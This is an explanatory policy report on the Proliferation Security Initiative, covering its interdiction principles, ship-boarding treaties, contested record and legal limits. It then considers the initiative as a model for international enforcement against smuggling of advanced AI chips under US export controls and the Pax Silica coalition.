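# The Proliferation Security Initiative as a model for AI coalitions and chip-control enforcement

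## How the Proliferation Security Initiative works

The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a US-led arrangement, launched in 2003, through which states help each other stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, their delivery systems and the materials for making them. It has no treaty, secretariat or budget of its own. The PSI is now of interest as a possible model for a coalition to stop the smuggling of AI chips, the advanced processors that train and run large AI models. Many of these chips are subject to US export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods to certain places, users or uses. The PSI's history may also hold lessons for the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US-drafted, non-binding text that states join, as they do the PSI, by endorsing it.

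### The So San and the Kraków speech

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate Navarra stopped a freighter called the So San in the Arabian Sea. The ship was registered in Cambodia, had a North Korean crew and was heading for Yemen. Under sacks of cement the boarding party found 15 Scud ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, along with 23 containers of nitric acid, an oxidiser for rocket engines. Ahlström notes in *The Proliferation Security Initiative* that sources differ on whether the So San was flying a Cambodian flag, which matters because the Spanish navy boarded on the ground that the ship was stateless. US forces took over and escorted the freighter towards their base at Diego Garcia. Yemen, which had bought the missiles legally, then protested. Neither Spain nor the United States had any legal basis for keeping them, and the So San sailed on and delivered its cargo.

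Five months later, on 31 May 2003, President George W. Bush announced the PSI in a speech in Kraków, saying that states must have "the means and authority" to seize such weapons in transit. Eleven states (Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States) drafted the Statement of Interdiction Principles and agreed to it in Paris on 4 September. Interdiction means stopping, searching or seizing cargo on its way to a buyer.

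The PSI did not fill the legal gap exposed by the So San case, although most accounts say it was built to do so. *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Dunne 2013), a study by a former head of counter-proliferation policy at the British customs authority, examines how later law would have applied to the case. If the ship had been flying a Cambodian flag, the navy would have needed Cambodia's permission to board. There would have been no international legal basis for seizing the missiles until the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, and even then only if Cambodia had written those sanctions into its own law. In the PSI, the eleven states promised to use existing law more vigorously and to improve it.

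### What endorsing states commit to

The Statement, published on the initiative's official website (Proliferation Security Initiative, 2018), is about two pages long and consists of a preamble and four commitments. The first, a general one, is to take "effective measures", alone or with others, to keep weapons of mass destruction, the missiles or aircraft that would deliver them and "related materials" from reaching or leaving any government or private group "of proliferation concern". The Statement does not list these materials or the governments and groups of concern. Dunne explains that the PSI uses "related materials" to mean dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, when they are on their way to a weapons programme. The participants involved in a given case decide between themselves who is of concern, so the same machine part can be ordinary trade or a target, depending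 on the buyer.

This scope has not changed. The joint statement from the initiative's twentieth-anniversary meeting (Proliferation Security Initiative, 2023) lists artificial intelligence, 3D printing and quantum computing among technologies that can make proliferation harder to control. But the governments that signed it also reaffirmed the 2003 principles as their framework, and those principles cover only weapons-related cargo.

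Endorsing states also agree to adopt "streamlined procedures" for sharing information about suspect shipments, to protect classified material they receive from others, and to set aside resources for the work. The PSI has no communications system for sharing this information. Each participant names a point of contact, and most then use the intelligence, diplomatic or police channels they already had.

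States also promise to review their national laws, strengthen them where necessary, and work on international law "in appropriate ways". Dunne thinks weak national law is probably the most significant obstacle the PSI faces, because nearly everything else in the text depends on national law.

The final commitment is a list of six specific actions. Endorsing states agree:

- not to carry such cargo, and not to let anyone under their jurisdiction carry it;
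- to board and search ships flying their own flag, on their own initiative or when another state shows good cause;
- to "seriously consider" letting other states board and search those ships;
- to stop and search suspect ships in their own waters, and to make entry to their ports conditional on a search;
- to make suspect aircraft in their airspace land for inspection, or to refuse them passage in advance;
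- to inspect and seize suspect cargo when their ports or airfields serve as transshipment points, where goods change ships or aircraft on the way to their final destination.

States agree to everything on the list only as far as their national legal authorities permit and consistently with international law. The commitments are also weaker where sovereignty is at stake. A state agrees to search its own ships, but only to consider letting a foreign navy search them.

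### What endorsement changes

To join, a government publicly announces that it endorses the Statement. By March 2024, 112 states had done so, according to *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. An endorsing state makes a political commitment to take the measures it is "able and willing" to take. There is no test of capability, although Dunne met officials from non-endorsing states who held back because they thought there was one.

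Endorsing the PSI gives no one new legal powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) makes the same point about the initiative as a whole. A statement of intent between governments doesn't alter the national statutes that let customs officers open containers, or the law of the sea that lets navies board ships. Endorsement can change how readily a state uses the powers it already has, which the Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative* describes as the main purpose. A state can also help without endorsing. Dunne points to US dealings with China, which stayed outside the PSI, over North Korean flights to Iran through Chinese airspace.

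### Ports, waters, airspace and the high seas

A state's powers are strongest in port, and Dunne reports that most PSI interdictions happen there, under customs law. These powers still vary a good deal. Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every state to control this trade, but it binds governments, and customs officers can enforce it against a shipping company only once national law contains the matching offence. Many states can detain goods in transit, which stay aboard during a port call, only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of UN sanctions. States usually have wider powers over cargo unloaded for transfer to another ship.

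The territorial sea starts outside the port and extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. It belongs to the coastal state, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through it if they do not harm that state's peace, good order or security. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lists twelve activities that count as harmful, and carrying weapons of mass destruction is not among them. Most governments conclude that they may not board a ship that is only passing through with such a cargo, while some hold that a coastal state can pass laws to allow it. The Statement does not resolve this disagreement.

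A coastal state has more freedom to act against aircraft than against ships, because it has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its land and territorial sea. It can refuse overflight, allow it on condition that the aircraft lands for inspection, or, in an extreme case, send fighters to force a landing. Turkey let an Iranian cargo plane bound for Syria enter its airspace only if it made a "technical stop" at Diyarbakir, and found small arms and mortar shells on board. These were conventional weapons, so the case fell outside the PSI. No state has a legal basis for a PSI interdiction of an aircraft over international waters.

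Under the law of the sea, a ship on the high seas is subject to the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, the state where it is registered. There are narrow exceptions that let a foreign warship board a ship it reasonably suspects of piracy, slave trading or unauthorised broadcasting, or one that has no nationality. Suspicion that a ship is carrying a nuclear centrifuge is not among these exceptions, so without the flag state's consent, a navy that has found such a ship can normally only follow it.

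### Ship-boarding agreements

Getting that consent used to mean working through diplomatic channels, which the Taipei Times (2004) called "unwieldy and time-consuming". A ship-boarding agreement is a binding bilateral treaty that settles the procedure in advance. The State Department modelled these treaties on arrangements it already used against drug smuggling. The United States signed its first with Liberia in February 2004 and now has 11. The others are with Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Belize, Croatia, Cyprus, Malta, the Marshall Islands, Mongolia, Panama, and St Vincent and the Grenadines.

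The list includes Mongolia, which has no coast, because shipowners may register their ships abroad and often do so where fees are low and rules are light. Panama's flag flew on more ships than any other when Bush (2004) welcomed its treaty in *Statement on the Panama-United States Proliferation Security Initiative Ship-Boarding Agreement*. The Bahamas had the third-largest registry when it signed in 2008. Liberia's is now the largest by tonnage, according to allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement*.

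The State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Marshall Islands* (2004) shows how boarding works under one of the initiative's treaties. When a US Navy or Coast Guard vessel meets a suspect ship beyond any state's territorial sea, the United States sends the Marshall Islands' maritime commissioner a request with the ship's name, position, ports of origin and destination, and the basis for the suspicion. The commissioner must acknowledge the request at once. The Marshall Islands may then board the ship with its own officers, authorise the Americans to board it, board it jointly with them, or refuse. If the United States receives no reply within four hours of the acknowledgement, it may assume it has permission to board.

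The clock for that presumption starts only when the flag state acknowledges the request, so it never starts if the registry doesn't respond. If the flag state acknowledges the request but doesn't answer it in time, the boarding party may only check documents, question the people aboard and search. Detaining the ship or its cargo requires further authorisation, and the flag state keeps the first right to seize and prosecute unless it waives that right. The rights are reciprocal, at least on paper, so the Marshall Islands' police could ask to board an American merchant ship.

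Terms vary by treaty. The Arms Control Association gives a two-hour limit for Liberia and Panama. The State Department's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Cyprus* (2005) requires the suspicion to be based on "sufficiently reliable information" and the results to be reported within ten days of the search.

The State Department's *U.S., Marshall Islands Sign Non-Proliferation Shipboarding Agreement* (2004) put the treaties' reach at more than half of the commercial fleet when only three had been signed. But that figure also counts unspecified agreements from other PSI partners, which under the Statement need only consider consenting to a boarding, so it is a generous estimate of the share of ships a US crew could board within hours. There is also no public record of how often the treaties have been used. Dunne found no count of boardings and no assessment of their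 effect, and no other leading PSI member had signed its own boarding treaty.

### From tip-off to seizure

Dunne works through hypothetical interdictions because governments don't publicise real ones. Suppose a container of dual-use machine parts has left the country where they were made and will change ships at a busy hub. An intelligence service in another country has linked the buyer to a missile programme.

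That country's government decides whether to share the information, and how much of it. If it shares too little because it wants to protect a source, the hub's officials may be unable to identify the right container from the ship's manifest, in which case the operation ends.

Customs at the hub then decides whether the tip amounts to reasonable suspicion, a term for which the PSI has no common definition. Some authorities will act only on evidence of an offence, which is a much higher standard. In a number of participating states, the enforcement authority pays the costs if the goods turn out to be lawful, and Dunne sees this as a cause of systematic reluctance to look for suspect cargo.

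If customs goes ahead, its officers try to identify the container before it is unloaded, then detain it on the quay. Transshipment makes this easier because the container may wait there or in a warehouse, and the ship can leave on schedule. If the container were staying aboard, officers would have to find it and get it unloaded during a short port call.

Once the container is open, officials must establish that the parts are meant for a weapons programme or that the shipment breaches UN sanctions as national law applies them. If the hub's law has no offence that covers transshipped goods, customs has to let the container go, even if the tip was sound. If the law does cover them, customs seizes the parts and either disposes of them or sends them back to the exporting country.

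If a tip arrives after the ship has sailed, stopping the cargo depends on the ship's operator and other governments. The informing government asks the operator to divert voluntarily and, at the same time, asks the flag state for permission to board. A third government has to agree to receive the ship in one of its ports. Diversion is better than boarding, even when the flag state consents, because it is unclear how a search party could reach and open one container in a loaded stack at sea. Dunne calls such cases extremely rare.

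### The experts' group and the exercises

The PSI has no headquarters, so participating states learn to work together mostly through meetings and exercises. The founding core group dissolved in 2005, and the Operational Experts Group took its place. The group has 21 members, including Russia, and its meetings usually last two days. Between plenary sessions, officials split into specialist groups on enforcement, intelligence, law and exercises, and they compare notes on real cases. The group decides procedural matters, such as its membership and where to meet next, by consensus. Its members are supposed to be the PSI's most active participants, but Dunne says that not all of them are.

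The exercises range from tabletop discussions to live operations with ships and aircraft. Singapore has hosted several under the name Deep Sabre. According to NTI, the second, in October 2009, brought about 2,000 personnel, 18 ships and eight aircraft from 19 PSI countries to Changi Naval Base, with India, Malaysia and Pakistan observing. Participants discussed the legal and practical issues, then intercepted a merchant ship playing the suspect and brought it to shore, where civilian agencies searched it.

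Only that last stage resembles ordinary PSI work, and critics complain that exercises give it too little attention. The US Navy led three of the four live exercises in 2012. Dunne prefers a table-top session held in Dubai that year, which involved no military forces and focused on a single container in port.

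## What the initiative has achieved and what is disputed

### Who has joined and who has not

The PSI's membership is easier to measure than its results. It grew from eleven founding states in 2003 to 93 endorsing states by 2008 and 98 by early 2012, according to *Proliferation Security Initiative*, a 2012 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. NTI lists Malaysia as the 103rd, in April 2014. Five African states brought the total to 111 at a meeting in Marrakesh in early 2024, and Madagascar became the 112th that March. Some accounts still give the pre-Marrakesh figure of 105.

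Joining could be politically risky. South Korea stayed out of an exercise that Japan hosted in 2007, reportedly to avoid antagonising North Korea, which had warned that it would treat South Korean membership as an act of war. South Korea endorsed the Statement of Interdiction Principles on 26 May 2009, the day after a North Korean nuclear test.

China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan have not endorsed the PSI. Zhang Yan, a senior Chinese arms control official, cited doubts about the legality of interdictions (Lanfranco 2005, *China Won't Sign On To PSI*). India also had legal doubts and resented Washington's public linking of the PSI to talks on a US-Indian civil nuclear deal, according to Arms Control Today's *Interdiction Initiative Results Obscure*. In March 2006 Indonesia rejected a direct request from Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, saying the PSI contravened the UN Convention on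 the Law of the Sea. Three months later its defence minister said the government was considering partial, case-by-case adherence. US officials nonetheless described Beijing as helpful on interdictions.

### The BBC China

The initiative's most famous success is the October 2003 seizure of nuclear equipment bound for Libya. A black-market network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold the equipment. In *Remarks at the National Defense University*, Bush (2004) described how a factory in Malaysia made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and how a computer firm in Dubai served as cover for shipping them to customers.

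American and British intelligence officers had spent years penetrating the network. In September 2003 they identified a consignment from the Malaysian factory, followed it to Dubai and watched it being loaded onto the BBC China, a freighter flying the flag of Antigua and Barbuda (U.S. Naval Institute, 2004). The German government approached the ship's owner, a Hamburg shipping company, which helped divert the ship after it passed through the Suez Canal. A US Navy vessel escorted it to an Italian port, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). The freighter had been less than two days from docking in Libya.

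The ship's owner had agreed to the diversion and the search took place in port, so Italian police did not need to chase the ship, and the operation did not depend on flag-state consent to a boarding on the high seas. Malaysia's police chief later said the parts were in five containers, in wooden boxes bearing the manufacturer's name (The Washington Times, 2004). Bush said the manifest listed the contents as used machine parts, but officials quoted in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand* said the cargo was not on the manifest at all.

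The searchers missed a container. It held parts for a more advanced type of centrifuge and reached Libya in March 2004, according to a report by international nuclear inspectors that the Mail & Guardian quoted. By then Libya had already agreed to give up its weapons programmes.

US officials quickly credited the PSI. Rice, then national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. John Bolton, the State Department's top arms control official, said the seizure had played a major and perhaps decisive part in Libya's decision to disarm.

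Boese, in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, compared these statements with the recollections of people who knew the operation. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time, told him that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and came out of earlier efforts to track the Khan network. A foreign official said that it was in the spirit of the PSI but was not a PSI operation. Rice weakened her claim in May 2005, saying that the initiative had provided the "framework for action", but an article under her name that August again called the case an early PSI success, as Kerr (2005) noted.

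Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary, defended giving the PSI credit on different grounds. He argued that when several PSI countries take part in an interdiction, it is impossible to say whether it was a PSI interdiction. Since the initiative exists to make such operations easier, he said, the administration would count any that succeeded.

Wolf's account fits the dates better, because the intelligence work was years old and the founders had agreed on their principles only weeks before the seizure. Germany had also stopped proliferation shipments before the PSI existed. The new initiative may have made Germany and Italy quicker to help, but none of the officials Boese quotes says it did. By Rademaker's test, the PSI would get credit even if it had made no difference.

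Secret talks on Libya's weapons had begun about six months before the seizure, but Libya had given no date for inspectors to visit. Inspectors were in the country within two weeks of the seizure, which suggests that it sped up a process already under way.

### Claimed interdictions

In May 2005 Rice said that the United States and ten partners had cooperated on 11 successful efforts in nine months. Robert Joseph, one of the PSI's architects, said in July 2006 that it had played a key role in helping to stop more than 30 shipments. Two years later, after leaving government, he and a former colleague wrote of "dozens of interdictions", but neither they nor Rice published a list of cases.

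Governments say that disclosing details would expose their sources and methods. US officials said at a 2008 briefing that participants also keep some operations from each other, so the officials did not know of all PSI activity. Officials also don't share a strict definition of success. One at the same briefing described it as stopping anything from going to a "proliferation destination".

The United States did release short descriptions of five cases that year, without naming the governments that acted. Boese, in *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed*, summarised them:

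| Date | Cargo | What happened | Legal basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for Iran's heavy-water reactor programme | A European government refused an export licence after a US tip-off | National export law |
| November 2006 | Steel plates for Iran, possibly for missiles | A third country stopped them and returned them to the supplier country | Security Council Resolution 1696 |
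| February 2007 | US-made equipment for Syria that could test missile parts | Port authorities seized it and returned it to the United States | None |
| April 2007 | A chemical for Iran used to make rocket propellant | An Asian government sent it back from its port | Security Council Resolution 1737 |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile-related cargo on a Syrian flight to and from North Korea | A government refused overflight after a US warning, and the flight did not take place | Security Council Resolution 1718 |

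These cases are better evidence than the totals because each has a date, a cargo and an outcome. They are also consistent with the view that customs and licensing officials do most PSI work, since none of the descriptions includes a boarding at sea. But four of the five transactions already broke national law or conflicted with a UN resolution, and Boese concludes that nobody can know whether states would have cooperated to stop them without the PSI.

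### What the auditors found

GAO had access that outside researchers lacked, but it could not establish the PSI's effect either. In a classified 2006 report, it recommended that the agencies involved develop measures of results, and Congress endorsed that recommendation in a 2007 law. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2008) found that no agency had developed such measures.

The State Department replied that it tracked the number of endorsing states, the number and complexity of exercises, and the ship-boarding agreements. GAO objected that all of these also depended on other governments, so they were a poor measure of what US agencies had contributed. It also found that countries outside the 20 leading members had hosted or co-hosted only six of the 36 exercises held in the first five years. The Department of Homeland Security and the FBI accepted a recommendation to develop their own measures, and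 the State and Defense departments agreed to work more closely with the other members.

Four years later, the measures were still not in place. In a 2012 review, GAO counted 22 meetings, exercises and other activities with US participation over three fiscal years, but could not determine how much they had improved countries' ability to stop shipments. The State Department had missed its target of 100 endorsing states for 2009 and then set no target for the next two years.

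Officials told GAO that they did not count interdictions because the PSI builds the capacity to interdict, but carrying out interdictions is beyond its scope, and they could not attribute successful ones to its activities. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier claims. The officials added that a rising count could reflect either better enforcement or more smuggling. That is a reasonable point about measurement, but it applies equally to the 11 efforts and the 30 shipments.

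GAO suggested tracking intermediate steps instead. An agency could record how many foreign officials attended a workshop on legal gaps, what they learned, and whether their governments later changed the law. The Defense Department partly agreed and promised to look for meaningful measures. The State Department rejected the recommendation, saying the PSI was a voluntary association of countries with unequal capabilities and must not "grade" them. But it supported a project to collect good practices that might help with later analysis.

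The Defense Department reported spending about $519,000 on PSI activities in one year, excluding salaries, ship fuel and other operating costs. A few extra seizures might justify an initiative this cheap, but GAO's reviews don't show whether it produced them.

### The argument over legality

Governments that object to the PSI fear it will weaken freedom of navigation. The rules on innocent passage expressly provide for ships carrying nuclear substances. These critics see a group of states announcing that it intends to stop such cargoes, without a UN mandate, as an attempt to change the rules through state practice.

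Participants reply that they act only under existing law. The five disclosed cases are consistent with this, because governments used their power over exports, ports and airspace. But governments can stretch lawful powers. Dunne notes that even if the Spanish navy could board the So San to check its nationality, this hardly justified searching the hold.

A second complaint is that enforcement is selective, since participants choose their own targets. Boese reports that Washington saw the PSI as a tool against Iran, North Korea and Syria but not against friends such as India and Pakistan, both of which had built covert nuclear procurement networks. The participants' promise to obey existing law does not resolve this complaint, because a government can lawfully refuse overflight to one country's missile parts while ignoring another's. Sanctions resolutions later provided a basis for action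 against Iran and North Korea that did not depend on the participants' choice of targets.

### The binding law that grew alongside it

The United States pressed for binding rules while it recruited states to the PSI. In autumn 2003, Bush proposed a Security Council resolution that would require all states to criminalise proliferation, enact strict export controls and secure sensitive materials. The Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004. Paragraph 10 calls on states to take "cooperative action" against illicit trafficking, and a US official text of October 2004, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, presented this as international recognition that cooperation like the PSI was useful and necessary. The paragraph does not give states a right to board foreign ships.

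The 2005 protocol to the maritime safety convention (the SUA Convention) went further on shipping by making it a crime to transport weapons of mass destruction and related materials by sea. It also set up a framework for boarding suspect ships, though boarding still requires the flag state's consent. The United States helped negotiate the protocol, and the Senate approved ratification in September 2008, according to GAO.

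UN Security Council Resolution 1718 of October 2006 obliged states to cooperate in preventing transfers of ballistic missiles and related technology to or from North Korea, and Resolution 1874 strengthened the sanctions in June 2009. After the Council tightened them again in late 2017, 17 PSI states issued a joint statement supporting the new measures.

Much of the PSI's visible record depends on this law. Three of the five disclosed interdictions relied on Security Council resolutions, all adopted in 2006, three years after the initiative began. Unlike the PSI's principles, a resolution gives a customs service or aviation authority a reason to act that it can defend to the exporter and to its own courts, if national law gives the resolution effect.

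Binding law was not always necessary, however. The BBC China seizure came before all of these instruments and succeeded because a shipowner and two governments cooperated. Port officials also need to know which container to open, and a resolution does not provide that information. In at least two of the five cases, the United States supplied the suspicion that led another government to act. The PSI encourages such exchanges, so its most plausible contribution is to make governments quicker to share warnings and readier to act on them. Even this remains hard to demonstrate, because governments mostly use channels that existed before 2003.

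### Since the Jeju meeting

States that endorse the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) met on the South Korean island of Jeju in May 2023 for its twentieth anniversary. They promised to draw up an action plan and to address newer methods of evasion, including cryptocurrency payments and technology transfers without a physical shipment. Their joint statement lists 66 states as supporters, far fewer than the PSI's full membership. The list omits Russia, which belongs to the experts' group that steers the PSI. It also omits six of the eleven countries that have ship-boarding agreements with the United States, including Liberia and the Marshall Islands.

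The PSI continued to recruit countries in 2024. From 31 January to 2 February, the United States and Morocco hosted a meeting in Marrakesh for 13 PSI members and 22 African countries that had not yet endorsed the initiative. It was the largest PSI event held in Africa. NTI's chronology ends with Madagascar's endorsement that March, and NTI stopped updating the page in April 2026, so the chronology is not evidence either way about exercises or US policy in 2025 and 2026.

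## Applying the model to AI chip smuggling

No one appears to have published a detailed proposal for a PSI for chips, so the comparison is based on structural similarities. The closest idea is in the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, which suggests that the United States and its allies help "transshipment-prone countries" build export control and supply-chain surveillance systems, as groundwork for a coalition of democracies. It starts from an American bill on tracking chips, not the PSI.

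### US chip controls in late 2026

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. It widened the restrictions a year later because companies such as Nvidia had kept selling China slightly slower chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences and enforces the rules. The controls still apply after chips leave the United States, so a company that sends them on from Malaysia to China needs a US licence.

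*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that BIS announced on 15 November 2026 and that took effect four days later. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS cited the risk of diversion, in which goods sold to a permitted buyer are then sent to a forbidden one. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

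The rule also covers remote access, since a Chinese company can rent chips over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia instead of importing them. Exporters to any country need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, or 95 servers with eight chips each. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

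Meanwhile, Washington itself licenses large chip sales to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November that the Commerce Department had approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The total included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The approvals are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they don't confirm any deliveries.

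### How many chips smugglers move

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolates from known cases, mostly press reports, using a model of two smuggling routes run many times with varying assumptions. On one route, shell companies buy small volumes from resellers in third countries and re-export them. On the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large volumes from server makers and send part of the stock to China.

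The result depends heavily on how many fronts exist and how much each one buys, and nobody outside the trade knows either figure. CNAS describes the estimate as a range of possible outcomes rather than a total of confirmed cases. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. It considers that data unreliable too, but the figure is of the same order of magnitude. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up about 10 per cent of the AI training compute China acquired in 2024, within a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

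A more recent case suggests that a single operation can be very large. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*. The charges are still allegations. CNAS mentions an earlier order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips, more than a third of the CNAS median for a whole year. The number would be lower if the servers held newer, more expensive chips.

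### Following a diverted shipment

Suppose a company in Singapore orders 300 servers, each with eight H100s, and says they are for its own data centre but plans to send them to China. This hypothetical order is the same size as the $120 million one, and real cases show what a partner government could do at each stage.

The best time to act is before the sale. A government that knows the buyer is a front can warn Washington or the manufacturer. Until November 2026 a sale like this needed no US licence unless the buyer had a Chinese parent, so stopping it depended largely on the seller choosing to refuse. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over possible diversion. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the department asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed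 on its "no sell" list the next month. By then the two companies had reportedly done a great deal of business; *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of deals worth $12 billion. Under the new rule a tip is more useful, because BIS can refuse the licence. One of the PSI's five disclosed cases, the refused European export licence, worked this way.

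Once the servers arrive in Singapore, they are ordinary goods held by their lawful owner, and customs has no reason to detain them. A partner can still inspect, as when BIS agents carried out an on-site check with local police in Singapore in June 2025 as part of the Megaspeed inquiry. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. Such a check could expose a shell company with no data centre. It would work less well against the second type of front in the CNAS model, which could show inspectors a real data centre after sending half its stock to China.

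The export from the hub to China is the stage most like a PSI interdiction. Smugglers have relabelled shipments as tea or toys, so customs needs a tip that identifies the container. If officers open it and find servers, the false declaration will usually give them grounds to hold it. But if the servers are declared accurately and the hub does not control their export, the exporter has broken only American law, which the hub's customs officers do not enforce. Malaysia's trade ministry partly addressed this problem in July 2025, when it began requiring permits to export or transship high-performance AI chips of US origin.

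After the servers reach China, partners can't recover them. They can only prosecute the people involved, which may deter other smugglers. Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million and charged them with fraud in February 2025. Singapore can bring a fraud charge whether or not it controls the export of chips.

The company could also keep all 300 servers in Singapore and rent them to a Chinese AI developer, so there would be no cargo to stop. At about 38 million units, the servers would be well over the new rule's threshold, but enforcing it requires knowing who the data centre's customers are, and customs services don't collect that information. Malaysia is considering a law on the supervision of data centres and the use of high-performance chips that might provide it. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*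 that the government announced that it was considering the law on 12 November, days before the US rule came out.

### Why partners have less reason to help

A government that stops centrifuge parts can cite Security Council Resolution 1540. No such resolution covers AI chips, and most countries treat them as lawful goods. The United States has tried to link semiconductors to the weapons rules. In 2022 BIS told Americans that helping China to produce advanced chips "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that US allies do not accept that reading. The PSI's own principles might cover a server bound for a missile laboratory as "related materials", but not one bound for a chatbot company.

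CSIS examined the law in the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. All can require licences for advanced chips by adding the chips to a control list. They have much less power to block a particular buyer or use, which they need when the buyer is a front company. EU members must use sanctions law to restrict a named company. Japan's list of restricted buyers covers only weapons programmes and certain military uses. CSIS found no ally that had publicly imposed such restrictions on Chinese AI firms.

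Even allies that have the power to act don't always act quickly. The Netherlands and Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023, but Japan didn't enforce its controls until July, and the Netherlands waited until September. China stocked up in the meantime. Its imports of this equipment rose to $5 billion in June and July 2023, from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, mostly from those two countries. CSIS concludes that weak legal authority can't fully explain their reluctance.

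The study deals with licensing, not seizure, and doesn't survey the South-East Asian hubs. Singapore and Malaysia have endorsed the PSI's principles, but Indonesia has not. Endorsement is of limited use for controlling chips because the principles cover only weapons-related cargo. But through it, officials in Singapore and Malaysia already have contacts for handling American tips and some experience of acting on them.

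China's economic weight is probably a greater obstacle than the law. The PSI mostly targeted Iran, North Korea and Syria, whose trade few members would miss. Even so, South Korea took six years to join. China is a major trading partner of every country whose help Washington would need. When the Netherlands moved closer to the American controls, the Chinese ambassador there warned that China "won't just swallow this". Hubs also earn money from the data centres at issue. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the November rule to reduce demand for AI computing in South-East Asia and to hit Malaysia hard.

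### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI and semiconductor supply chains, is the existing group most like a PSI for chips. The US launched it in December 2025, and about two dozen countries have joined. Like the PSI, it is non-binding. It encourages members to coordinate export controls and, unlike the PSI, offers them access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*).

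On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for identifying and protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, including ports. The signatories propose five working groups:

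- innovation policy;
- adoption of AI across the economy;
- supply chain cooperation;
- "safe harbours and supply chain security hubs";
- security and resilience.

On enforcement, the declaration calls for countries to apply their national policies more strongly. That is vaguer than the PSI's list of specific actions. A working group could draw up a similar list for chips.

The signatories are an awkward fit for that job. Of the five countries that the November rule singles out for diversion risk, only Singapore signed. BIS announced the rule the day Singapore signed, making it a trusted partner and a listed diversion risk at once. India also signed, although it has never endorsed the PSI.

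The Silicon Highway, a cargo-verification system proposed by the US State Department, might help with finding the right container. The department invited bids in August 2026 for a system starting in Panama, with up to $50 million in funding. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) says the system would combine manifests, customs declarations and shipping records, use AI to assess risk, and speed up qualifying cargo. It could not confirm that anyone had won the contract by mid-November. Smugglers are unlikely to enrol their own shipments, so using the system against them would depend on spotting discrepancies in the records of everyone else's cargo.

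Washington has also considered making Pax Silica exclusive. In August 2026 Reuters reported a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had signed a looser American statement on AI in June. The draft warns them that they cannot belong to both Pax Silica and China's rival framework. Kazakhstan, which has large mineral reserves, is the only country known to have joined both. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a US official who doubted that a country could be a trusted partner while signing up to a Chinese initiative with a competing vision. Reuters could not establish when or in what form Washington would send the letter.

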